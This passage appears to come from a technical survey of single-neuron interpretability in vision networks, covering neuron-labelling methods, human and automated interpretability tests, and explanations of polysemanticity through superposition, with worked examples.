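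The method from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* did best of the five, even though here it could use only one concept per neuron. It was the only one designed to fit the whole range of values. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think one reason is that the two methods use only the highest values and give descriptions that are too specific.

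FALCON was not among the methods tested. In a preliminary comparison on the ResNet-50, with SigLIP in place of human raters, MILAN reached a correlation of 0.09, Network Dissection 0.12 and CLIP-Dissect 0.19. Longer descriptions captured some of what a single phrase misses. When the linear method could combine several class labels, 4.4 on average, its correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

Correlations from different papers are hard to compare. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used SigLIP and the ImageNet validation photographs on the final layer of a ResNet-50, but their correlation for CLIP-Dissect is only about 0.03. The order of the methods within one study is more reliable than the absolute values, although it also varies somewhat.

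One way to cover more of a neuron's response range is to describe its low end separately. In *Letting the neural code speak*, a language model wrote one description from the 15 images with the highest predicted response and another from the 15 with the lowest. For neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system, images generated from the second description pushed 97.6% of neurons below the 5th percentile of their responses to natural images. In V1, an earlier stage, this worked for only 56%. A model of the neurons predicted these responses, which were not checked with new recordings. Describing the low end would probably help less in the final layer of a ResNet, where values can't go below zero and a low value often means only that nothing relevant is in the picture.

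This suggests caution in interpreting captions built from top images. FALCON's words for the komondor neuron are a reasonable guess at what produces its highest values, but they don't establish that it has low values for everything else, or what an intermediate value means.

### Using the words to diagnose mistakes

The distinction matters when researchers use such words to explain why a classifier went wrong. A linear classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of the neurons' values. Kalibhat and colleagues find the largest terms in the sum for the class the classifier chose, and read those neurons' words. In one case the classifier labelled a picture of a goose as "wing", and they suggest it relied on an aircraft-like shape and the sky. In another, a green mamba was largely hidden, and the words described the tree and its branches.

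The size of each term is exact, but the description of its neuron is uncertain. A neuron with a middling value can still contribute a lot if its weight is large, and descriptions based on top images are least reliable at middling values. The largest term also needn't be the cause of the mistake. If a neuron adds 3 to the scores for both "wing" and "goose", it doesn't affect which of the two wins, so it would be better to compare the terms for the wrong class with those for the right one. Kalibhat and colleagues show individual examples but don't measure how often the descriptions identify the real cause.

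Labels can also help people search a network for suspicious neurons before anything goes wrong. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) averages the CLIP vectors of a neuron's cropped top images and labels the neuron with the closest concept from a list, or leaves it unlabelled if no concept is similar enough. This is safer for an audit than labelling every neuron, because the unlabelled neurons show which parts of the network still need checking.

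## Other tests of whether a single neuron is interpretable

The share of neurons that count as interpretable depends heavily on the test. By the threshold that Kalibhat and colleagues use, 0.68% of the neurons in the final layer of a supervised ResNet-50 are interpretable. People could give a valid description for 76% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet.

### Overlap with outlined regions

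The higher figure comes from *Network Dissection* (2017) by Bau, Zhou and colleagues. Their method compares a neuron's map with outlines in labelled pictures. The pictures come from Broden, a collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".

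The method first finds a cut-off for each neuron that only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures exceed. It then enlarges the neuron's map to the size of the picture, marks the area above the cut-off, and compares this area with the outline of each concept:

overlap = area both marked and labelled / area marked, labelled or both

This measure, called intersection over union, is the same as in the pet example but uses areas instead of numbers of images. The method adds up the intersections and the unions over the whole collection, then divides the first total by the second. A neuron counts as a detector if its score for some concept exceeds 0.04, and the concept with the highest score becomes its label.

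A score of 0.04 is easy to reach for small concepts. Suppose a concept covers 0.5% of the pictures' area, as much as the neuron marks. The neuron passes if about 8% of its marked area falls on the concept. For large concepts, 0.04 can be impossible to reach. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the area, a neuron that marks 0.5% scores less than 0.5 / 12.5, or 0.04, even if all of its marked area falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the method is better suited to comparing networks than to counting their detectors.

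A neuron fails the test if Broden has no label for its concept, even if its meaning is clear. The method also keeps only the best label for each neuron, so a neuron with several meanings can pass. Zhou and colleagues show one in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets.

The 76% comes from human judgments rather than the overlap score. The network was an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Three raters looked at the image patches that most activated each neuron and described them in short phrases. Raters then judged whether the most common or most confident phrase was valid, and the neuron counted as interpretable if they accepted it. Zhou and colleagues also sorted these neurons by type of concept.

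| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Share | Colours and textures | Objects | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 108 | 109 | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 91 | 127 | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 35 | 114 | 71% |

The last column covers only the interpretable neurons. In conv5, 71% of 194 is about 138 neurons, so the automatic labels were right for roughly 54% of all neurons in the layer. The same calculation gives 22% for conv1. The raters judged each phrase on 15 highly activating images, so they could not tell whether a phrase was too broad.

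The method also ranks networks differently than the threshold does. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained without labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and that a network trained on labelled scenes had the most detectors overall. In the count by Kalibhat and colleagues, the supervised network came last by a wide margin. The two studies tested different self-supervised networks, and the older ones learned from tasks such as colouring photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles. Still, a ranking under one definition may not hold under another.

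### Clear top images and poor detection

A neuron can be bad at detecting something even when almost all the images that activate it most show that thing. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested neurons in an AlexNet on 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. For one neuron, 59 of the 60 most activating photographs showed monarch butterflies. But the set contained 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 were only 5% of them, and 72 monarchs did not activate the neuron at all.

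A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also more photographs of other things. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from the rest, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else. This is partly because only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch. A neuron that wrongly responded to 1% of the other photographs would produce about 7,200 false alarms.

Gale and colleagues suggest that a neuron can reasonably be called an object detector if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They found no neuron in AlexNet's hidden layers that met this standard. They also examined the neuron with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" in each of three other networks. Fewer than 75% of each neuron's top 60 photographs showed buses, and one neuron's top 60 included none.

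These results show that the neurons don't match whole object classes, but the neurons may still be meaningful. For example, a neuron that responds to orange and black wings would not respond to monarchs with folded wings, but would respond to other orange and black butterflies. Gale and colleagues think the monarch neuron responds to some unknown property that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere.

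For each neuron, they also generated 100 synthetic images that activate it strongly, and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for only 4.3% of the neurons in conv5. Zhou and colleagues counted 114 of the 256 neurons in conv5, or 45%, as standing for objects. The two AlexNets had different training data, but the synthetic images and the stricter rule for agreement probably explain much of the gap. Every output neuron in AlexNet stands for a known class, yet only 59.3% of them passed the test with synthetic images, so the test misses many neurons whose meaning is certain.

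### Asking people to predict the response

People can also show that they understand a neuron by predicting what activates it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and tried to pick the one that activates it strongly. They didn't have to name anything, so the result doesn't depend on a vocabulary.

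The experiment covered 767 neurons from layers throughout nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. With natural photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic examples helped less. The 80% is an average accuracy, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the neurons are interpretable. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 60% of the trials and guessed correctly in another 20%.

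The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, then almost ten years old, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images. No newer network was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, even though some were much more accurate classifiers.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether neurons that are active on few images are easier to predict, and found no meaningful relation. This is some evidence against Kalibhat and colleagues' use of rare, very high values as a sign that a neuron is interpretable, although the neurons they studied all came from final layers.

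The good scores depend on extreme images. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from the 99th percentile of the neuron's values. Only about 12,800 of the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs activate the neuron more strongly than these, yet accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to guessing. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Neurons that were easy to predict with the most extreme images often became hard to predict with less extreme ones.

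One could object that the harder test is unfair because the less extreme photographs activate the neuron for a different reason. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activation values have a single peak and taper off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. But a neuron that responds strongly to wheels and moderately to spider webs could also produce a smooth curve, so we can't tell from the curve whether the drop comes from weaker examples of one concept or from other concepts.

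Another problem is that participants can succeed by elimination. If all nine of the least activating images show corn, a new picture of corn is probably the wrong answer, whatever the neuron responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replacing the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's range. Without elimination, participants should then have scored about 50%. They scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

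In the 2023 experiment, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. After subtracting the new baselines, Colin and colleagues conclude that the transformer is easier to predict, because it scored 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 scored 23. But the ResNet-50 had a higher baseline and so less room to improve. As a share of the distance between the baseline and 100%, both networks gain about 57%. The difference between them is small enough to disappear when the correction changes, which fits the broader finding that most of the nine networks were about equally easy to predict.

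The test also doesn't penalise a neuron for having several meanings. If the nine examples show mushrooms and water towers, as they might for DINO's neuron 188, a participant can correctly match a new photograph of either one.

### Replacing people with a similarity model

Human tests are expensive. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 neurons in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two test photographs q, they calculate

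Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating examples

The strongly activating photograph should have the higher Δ. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(k × (Δ(strong photograph) − Δ(weak photograph)))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the constant k to match the range of the human scores, using 5% of the neurons that people had already rated. Averaging p over 20 pairs of photographs gives the neuron's Machine Interpretability Score.

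The score predicts human performance well. Its correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 for individual neurons, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data, and 0.98 for network averages. The researchers also used the score to choose new neurons in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, taking the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring from each. In a test, 236 people found the high-scoring neurons easier to predict than random ones and the low-scoring neurons harder. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers made their predictions before collecting the participants' answers.

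They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Most of the variation came from the lowest-scoring neurons. Some networks had a separate group of neurons that scored only slightly above 0.5, while their other neurons scored about as well as those in other networks. Scores tended to be higher in wider layers and in deeper layers, except for a drop near the end of the network.

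More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Within a single ResNet-50, the average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training photographs, then slowly declined as accuracy rose. Accuracy explains only about 25–30% of the differences in score between networks. The networks also differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself makes neurons less clear.

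Other measures give different results on this point. Dreyer and colleagues report that wider and more accurate networks tend to have more specialised neurons. They define a neuron's clarity as the average pairwise similarity of its cropped top images, computed from the vectors of a model such as CLIP. They also measure how polysemantic the neuron is, which the two-choice task doesn't do, by splitting these images into two clusters and scoring how much the clusters differ. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and accuracy, but they compared only six networks and tested learned directions instead of neurons.

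The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weaknesses as the task it imitates. It uses only extreme images, and it gives credit for answers reached by elimination. Even before training, the ResNet-50 scored well above 0.5. Neurons with random weights probably respond to simple properties such as colour or brightness, which would make a neuron's top images look alike. A high score shows that the strongly activating images have something visible in common, but what they share may be very simple.

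### One invented neuron under every test

A hypothetical neuron in the final layer of SimCLR's ResNet-50 is tested on 50,000 photographs. Using Kalibhat and colleagues' scaling, its activation is between 0.25 and 0.30 for 60 close-ups of bicycle wheels, about 0.10 for 440 other photographs with spoked wheels and 600 of spider webs and open umbrellas, and about 0.01 for the remaining 48,900.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
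|---|---|---|
| More than 10 photographs above 0.34 | None | Fails |
| Overlap above 0.04, if "wheel" is in the vocabulary | 0.11 | Passes |
| Overlap above 0.04, if "bicycle" is the closest concept | 0.03 | Fails |
| At least 75% of the top 60 photographs show the same thing | 100% | Passes |
| More hits than misses, and more hits than false alarms | No such threshold | Fails |
| Two-choice task with extreme photographs | Nearly 100% correct | Very clear |
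| Two-choice task at the 99th percentile | About 71% correct | Less clear |
| Machine Interpretability Score | 0.94 | Very clear |

The overlap scores assume that the neuron marks 0.5% of the labelled area, and that wheels cover 1% of the labelled area and contain 30% of what the neuron marks. The shared area is then 0.15%, and the overlap is 0.15 / (1 + 0.5 − 0.15), or 0.11. Whole bicycles cover 2% and contain 15% of what the neuron marks, so the shared area is 0.075% and the overlap is 0.075 / (2 + 0.5 − 0.075), or 0.03. The same neuron therefore fails the test if "wheel" isn't on the list.

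The neuron is a poor detector of spoked wheels. With a threshold above 0.10, it detects only 60 of the 500 wheels. If the wheels are evenly mixed with the webs and umbrellas around 0.10, any threshold low enough to detect half of the wheels also includes more webs and umbrellas than wheels.

The mixture also explains the drop in the two-choice task. At the 99th percentile, about the 500th photograph from the top, 42% of the photographs show wheels and 58% show webs or umbrellas. If people recognise the wheels and guess on the rest, they are right 71% of the time (42% plus half of 58%). At the 95th percentile, around the 2,500th photograph, they can only guess.

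For the machine score, suppose Δ is 0.40 for the wheel and −0.05 for the other photograph, and k is 6. Then p = σ(6 × 0.45), or about 0.94. Kalibhat and colleagues would exclude this neuron, but its score is higher than the average score of any of the 835 networks.

### Why the published shares differ so much

Only some of the published results are shares of neurons, and these are the ones we can compare.

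| Standard | Network and layer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People accept a written description of the top patches | AlexNet trained on scenes, conv5 | 76% |
| People accept the Network Dissection label | Same layer | 54% |
| High values on more than 10 photographs | BYOL, final layer | 26% |
| At least 80% of people see an object in synthetic images | AlexNet trained on objects, conv5 | 4.3% |
| High values on more than 10 photographs | Supervised ResNet-50, final layer | 0.68% |

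In AlexNet, the share of neurons that people judge interpretable varies by layer, but only between 49% and 76%. Replacing free descriptions with a fixed vocabulary lowers the conv5 figure from 76% to 54%, although some of the rejected labels may have been wrong for other reasons. The standard of success can matter much more, since requiring most people to recognise an object in synthetic images gives a figure less than a tenth of the count of object neurons from natural patches.

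Results differed more between trained networks with the threshold on high values than with any other test in this comparison. The 2023 experiment included a supervised ResNet-50, and people predicted its neurons about as well as those of the other networks. The experiment tested layers throughout the network, so it can't show that neurons in the final layer are equally easy to understand. Still, the result is evidence against treating 0.68% as the share of neurons that people can understand.

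However, the 76% comes from a lenient test, in which a phrase only has to fit a neuron's top patches. The harder tests show that such a phrase can reveal little about the rest of the neuron's behaviour.

### The case for single neurons

Some researchers think the usual tests make single neurons look less interpretable than they are. *Letting the neural code speak* argues that brain studies typically show a neuron a few hundred or a few thousand images. If none of them contains what the neuron responds to most, the images in the set that activate it most will look like an incoherent mixture. A larger search may reveal a clear preference.

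The 2026 paper tests this idea on 438 neurons from V1 and 205 from V4 in macaque monkeys. No animal could look at enough pictures, so the researchers used a model of the neurons, called a "digital twin", to screen 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Pictures were then generated from a description of each neuron's top 15 photographs and adjusted in position, size and rotation. For 96.1% of neurons in both areas, the best of these pictures had a predicted response above the 95th percentile. Random photographs adjusted in the same way reached that level for only 8% to 9% of neurons.

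This is good evidence that most of these neurons have a preference that words can describe. The result also holds up fairly well under a stricter cut-off, since 84.4% of V4 neurons passed the 99th percentile and none did with random photographs. But the researchers kept only neurons whose responses the twin predicted well, which in V4 was 52% of those recorded. If none of the others had a describable preference, the share in V4 would fall to about 50%, which is still far above most counts for the final layers of vision networks.

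The test is also easier in one respect, because the invented wheel neuron would pass it even if nobody knew about the spider webs. A new picture of a bicycle wheel would activate the neuron far more than 95% of photographs do. The researchers acknowledge that reaching the top few percent doesn't mean matching the original 15 photographs, and that the language model, the image generator and the digital twin may share biases because all three learned from pictures similar to those in ImageNet.

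The argument about too few images applies to some tests of vision networks. The requirement of more than 10 photographs excludes neurons for rare things, and Zhou and colleagues concede that a neuron will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden. Neurons in AlexNet also match far more concepts than random directions do, so single neurons are special to some degree. Zimmermann and colleagues also take their participants' above-chance scores as a sign that studying single neurons isn't entirely misguided, though they say the scores don't rule out codes that use many neurons.

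But a larger collection of images mainly helps to find the ones that produce a neuron's strongest responses. The 2023 experiment chose its photographs from the full ImageNet training set, which has about as many images as the monkey study screened. People still predicted responses much worse at the 99th percentile than at the extreme.

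## Why one neuron responds to several concepts

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, as DINO's neuron 188 does to mushrooms and water towers. An early example comes from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), which describes a search for images that maximise the response of neurons in the last hidden layers of an image classifier. For one neuron, the search produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub from every starting point. For other neurons, it produced a single recognisable thing, such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

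The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. But neurons can also respond to several concepts when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### The argument for superposition

The argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* has four steps:

1. Images have more useful properties than a layer has neurons.
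2. Only a few of these concepts occur in any one image.
3. Concepts can therefore share neurons along slightly overlapping directions, because the overlap causes errors mainly when several of them occur together.
4. Training favours this arrangement over leaving concepts out, so individual neurons end up mixing concepts.

The shortage of neurons is an assumption, and it isn't obviously true of some final layers. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final neurons, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Broden lists 1,197 concepts. A supervised ResNet-50 could therefore use a separate neuron for each class and have half the layer left over. A ResNet-18 has to separate the same 1,000 classes with 512 neurons, so the class directions can't all be at right angles. SimCLR trains without class labels and has to distinguish each photograph from the others, which could make many more properties useful.

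It's easier to accept that concepts are rare. Most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most photographs contain no mushroom.

The third step relies on the fact that a layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√2048, or ±0.022. If an image contains ten concepts, their combined interference with an eleventh is typically about √10 × 0.022, or 0.07, compared with a signal of 1 if the eleventh were present. With 500 concepts, the interference would be about 0.5.

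A single neuron can respond to a great many concepts even when the concepts overlap little with each other. Suppose a layer stores 20,000 concepts, each of which raises 20 randomly chosen neurons out of 2,048 by the same amount. Two concepts share 20 × 20 / 2,048, or about 0.2 neurons on average, so their average cosine similarity is only 0.01. But each neuron responds to 20,000 × 20 / 2,048, or about 195 concepts on average.

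### Three concepts and two neurons

A layer with two neurons and three concepts is small enough to work out by hand. Each concept gets a vector of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two, the farthest apart that three directions in a plane can be. For example, mushrooms can be (0.5, 0.87), water towers (0.5, −0.87) and wheels (−1, 0). These values can be negative, unlike the final values of a ResNet.

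The neurons' values for an image are the sum of the directions of the concepts in that image. The reading for a concept is the projection of those values onto the concept's direction.

| Concepts in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Mushroom reading | Water tower reading | Wheel reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Water tower | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
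| Wheel | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Mushroom and water tower | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic because its activation rises equally for mushrooms and water towers. The layer as a whole still loses no information when the image contains only one concept. Interference gives the two absent concepts readings of −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero removes this error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and evidence, that this works however strong the concept is.

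When an image contains both a mushroom and a water tower, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. Doubling all the readings would correct this, but a mushroom on its own would then have a reading of 2. A weak concept can disappear. If the mushroom has strength 1 and the water tower 0.4, the water tower's reading is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which becomes zero. When all three concepts are equally strong, both neurons have the value 0, just as they do for an image with none of the concepts, so no method of reading the neurons can tell the two images apart.

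How much this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose each concept is either present at strength 1 or absent, and occurs independently in a proportion p of images. The expected squared error, added up over the three concepts, is

1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative to sharing is to give two of the concepts a neuron each, drop the third and always guess its average. This gives an error of p − p², where p is the fraction of images that contain each concept. If p is 1%, dropping a concept causes about 65 times as much error as sharing. The two errors are equal when p is one third, and sharing causes more error above that.

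### What training finds

*Toy Models of Superposition* tests whether training produces such arrangements. A small network is trained to compress a list of concept values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. Each value is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and errors on important concepts count more.

With five concepts and two dimensions, the number of concepts the network stored depended on how often their values were zero. When the values were rarely zero, it stored only the two most important concepts, each in its own dimension. At 80% zeros, it stored four concepts in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

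Superposition appeared only when the network set negative outputs to zero, an operation known as a ReLU. Without it, the loss that training reduces is approximately

Σ importance of i × (1 − length of i²)² + Σ importance of j × (overlap of i and j)²

The first sum measures the error from leaving concepts out, and the second, over all ordered pairs, measures the error from interference. For three equally important concepts at 120 degrees, the first sum is zero and the second has six terms of (−½)², or 1.5 in total. Dropping one concept and putting the other two at right angles gives a total of only 1, which is better than representing all three. With a ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error when only one concept is present, so the 1.5 becomes zero.

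These experiments show that training can produce superposition, although the paper says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The synthetic concepts were also known in advance. In a trained vision network, researchers have to find the concepts and their directions before they can count them.

### Which concepts share neurons

If concepts interfere only when they occur together, the best ones to combine are those that rarely occur together. In the toy experiments, the network put pairs that never occurred together in opposite directions. It put pairs that always occurred together at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, it merged two such concepts, a and b, into one direction, (a + b)/√2, and no longer represented the difference between them.

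The concepts a neuron mixes may therefore depend on the training photographs as well as on chance. Mushrooms and water towers seldom appear in the same picture, so they could plausibly share a neuron. If the photographs do influence the mixtures, two networks trained on the same photographs could have similar ones, so a mixture that appears in both isn't necessarily a single concept.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that mutual exclusion may be more fundamental than rarity. They trained a toy network to store 40 concepts in 12 dimensions. The concepts formed two groups of 20, and an input contained at most one concept from each group. A concept from each group appeared 75% of the time, so 56% of inputs contained two concepts. The network still recovered 94% of the variance. It overlapped concepts within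 each group but kept the two groups at right angles.

This is good evidence that patterns of co-occurrence affect which directions overlap. It doesn't show that rarity is unimportant, because each of the 40 concepts was present in fewer than 4% of inputs. The classes in ImageNet meet both conditions, since each class is rare and each photograph has only one label.

### Mixing with neurons to spare

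A neuron can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, one per neuron, so the concepts' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles and the layer has lost no information. Shi and colleagues use this example to distinguish polysemantic neurons, which depend on the choice of axes, from overlap between concepts, which a rotation doesn't change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the architecture sets the axes while training determines the directions, and the two need not match.

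Aligning concept directions with individual neurons gives the network no advantage if the next step only takes weighted sums, because its weights can undo any rotation. Alignment matters with a ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. In the rotated example, a ReLU would change the second concept's direction from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), which is only 45 degrees from the first.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, adding a ReLU to the hidden layer led many neurons to represent just one concept. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) also credits operations that act on each neuron separately with making some neurons interpretable.

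The final layer of a ResNet falls between these cases. The ReLU comes just before the averaging, which makes training somewhat more likely to align concepts with neurons. But a linear classifier takes weighted sums of the resulting 2,048 numbers, so it works equally well if we rotate them and adjust its weights. We should therefore expect concepts to align only partly with neurons in this layer.

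Other details of training may also matter. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer distinct concept detectors in an AlexNet after adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training. They suspect it makes rotating the axes easier. But batch normalisation can't be the deciding factor, because a ResNet that uses it had more distinct detectors than AlexNet did.

A neuron can also respond to several concepts because of the random weights it had at the start of training. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), as described by Shi and colleagues, studied this in networks with at least as many neurons as concepts. The initial weights can place several concepts closest to the same neuron, and training that rewards sparse activity or adds noise can keep them there. A network might also spread each concept over several neurons, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope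 Lens* (2022) compares to population codes in the brain.

Some neurons may seem polysemantic because the property they respond to varies continuously. For example, a neuron might respond most to orange and less to neighbouring hues. If the list of concepts includes red and yellow but not orange, the neuron appears to respond to two colours. A set of neurons with overlapping ranges is a reasonable way to represent hue, even when plenty of neurons are available. Something similar could happen with size or edge angle, and some properties may need several directions at once. This explanation doesn't work well for the yellow dog and the bathtub, which aren't neighbours on any obvious scale.

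Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained networks. Adding neurons is an indirect test, because if neurons respond to several concepts when a layer has too few neurons, a wider layer should have neurons for more concepts. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from an AlexNet and widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons. The network then had detectors for many more distinct concepts, although its accuracy hardly changed. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, made no significant difference.

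The first increase is consistent with a shortage of neurons, but a larger set of neurons also has more chances to match a concept on Broden's list. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the levelling-off occurs either because AlexNet has a limited ability to separate concepts or because only a limited number of separate concepts help with recognising scenes. If the second explanation is right, a wide final layer might have more neurons than it needs, in which case a shortage would not explain its polysemantic neurons.

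### Neurons and random directions

If training had no tendency to align concepts with neurons, a random direction should be as easy to interpret as a single neuron. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported this result in networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs. The sets of images with the highest values along random directions seemed as meaningful as the sets for single neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues also found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for neurons.

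Bau and colleagues tested whether training aligns concepts with individual neurons by randomly rotating the representation in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. If it does, rotation should reduce the number of distinct concepts that the layer's axes match. If interpretable directions are instead common everywhere in the representation, rotation should change which concepts the axes match but not how many. The number fell by 80%, which supports the view that training aligns concepts with neurons.

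They also rotated the layer gradually, and the number of concepts fell as the rotation increased. In a later version of the study, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of concepts fell in both, but it fell further in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

A neuron that detects buses illustrates the reason for the drop. After a random rotation of 256 neurons, each new axis is a weighted sum of all the old ones, with weights typically around 1/√256, or 1/16. The bus neuron therefore contributes only about a sixteenth of its value to any one axis, mixed with contributions from the 255 other neurons.

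The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, which can seem coherent for almost any direction. Suppose a layer gave all 50 validation photographs of a class the same vector. Those photographs would then have the same value along any direction, so the top 50 for a random direction would normally all belong to one class and look coherent, even if the direction gave intermediate values to hundreds of other classes. Real vectors vary within a class, but similar photographs still tend to have similar vectors.

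Network Dissection's overlap score is also lowered by places where a concept appears without a strong response. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated direction for heads. Its top patches look highly consistent, but its overlap score is lower than the best single neuron's. Someone who looked only at the top patches could easily think the direction was as good as the neuron.

The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%, but the number of interpretable directions may have fallen by less. If many rotated axes matched the same few concepts, the count of distinct concepts would fall even though each axis had a match. This could happen if a few highly variable neurons dominated most of the weighted sums. The count was still about a fifth of the original, so some random directions do match concepts by this test.

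Klindt and colleagues compared single neurons with sums of two neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50. They scored each by how similar its five most activating images were, and found that most sums scored lower than the better of their two neurons. This comparison favours neurons, because if all three scores were random draws from the same distribution, the sum would score highest only a third of the time. The rotation experiment is stronger evidence for neurons because it compares two complete sets of axes.

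Neurons are better than random axes, but learned directions can be better still, as Colin and colleagues found in experiments with people. Klindt and colleagues grouped images that produced similar activity in the same early layer and used the centre of each group as a direction. The images that scored highest along each direction were more similar to one another than the images that most activated a single neuron.

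Klindt and colleagues found that learned directions had an advantage over single neurons even in untrained networks, which have not yet learned any concepts to pack together. Part of the advantage therefore comes from similarities between the images themselves or from the architecture, so the advantage alone doesn't prove superposition.

Individual neurons seem able to align with concepts even when a network is trained without labels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable neurons in both supervised and unsupervised models. So a network trained either way can have some neurons with clear meanings and others that mix concepts.

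### From MoCo to SimCLR

If different networks learn similar concepts but align them differently with their neurons, a weighted sum of neurons in one network should match a single neuron in another. Kalibhat and colleagues tested this by learning a linear map from MoCo's final layer to SimCLR's. For each SimCLR neuron, the map has one weight for every MoCo neuron. Training adjusts the weights to make

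‖Zᵀ × MoCo's values − SimCLR's values‖²

as small as possible over a set of images, where Z is the table of weights.

Most of the weights were close to zero. Kalibhat and colleagues kept only those more than four standard deviations above the mean, then compared the top images of the MoCo neurons with the words FALCON had produced for the SimCLR neuron. They show seven examples of this comparison.

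| SimCLR neuron | Some of its words | Matching MoCo neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | komondor, shaggy, corded | 139, 417 |
| 108 | glass, bottle cap | 405, 493 |
| 8 | red curtain, theatre | 56, 165 |
| 56 | car wheel, hubcap | 418, 511 |
| 116 | wild dog, spotted | 68, 412, 435 |
| 280 | staircase, stair railing | 24 |
| 499 | pineapple, tropical | 139, 246 |

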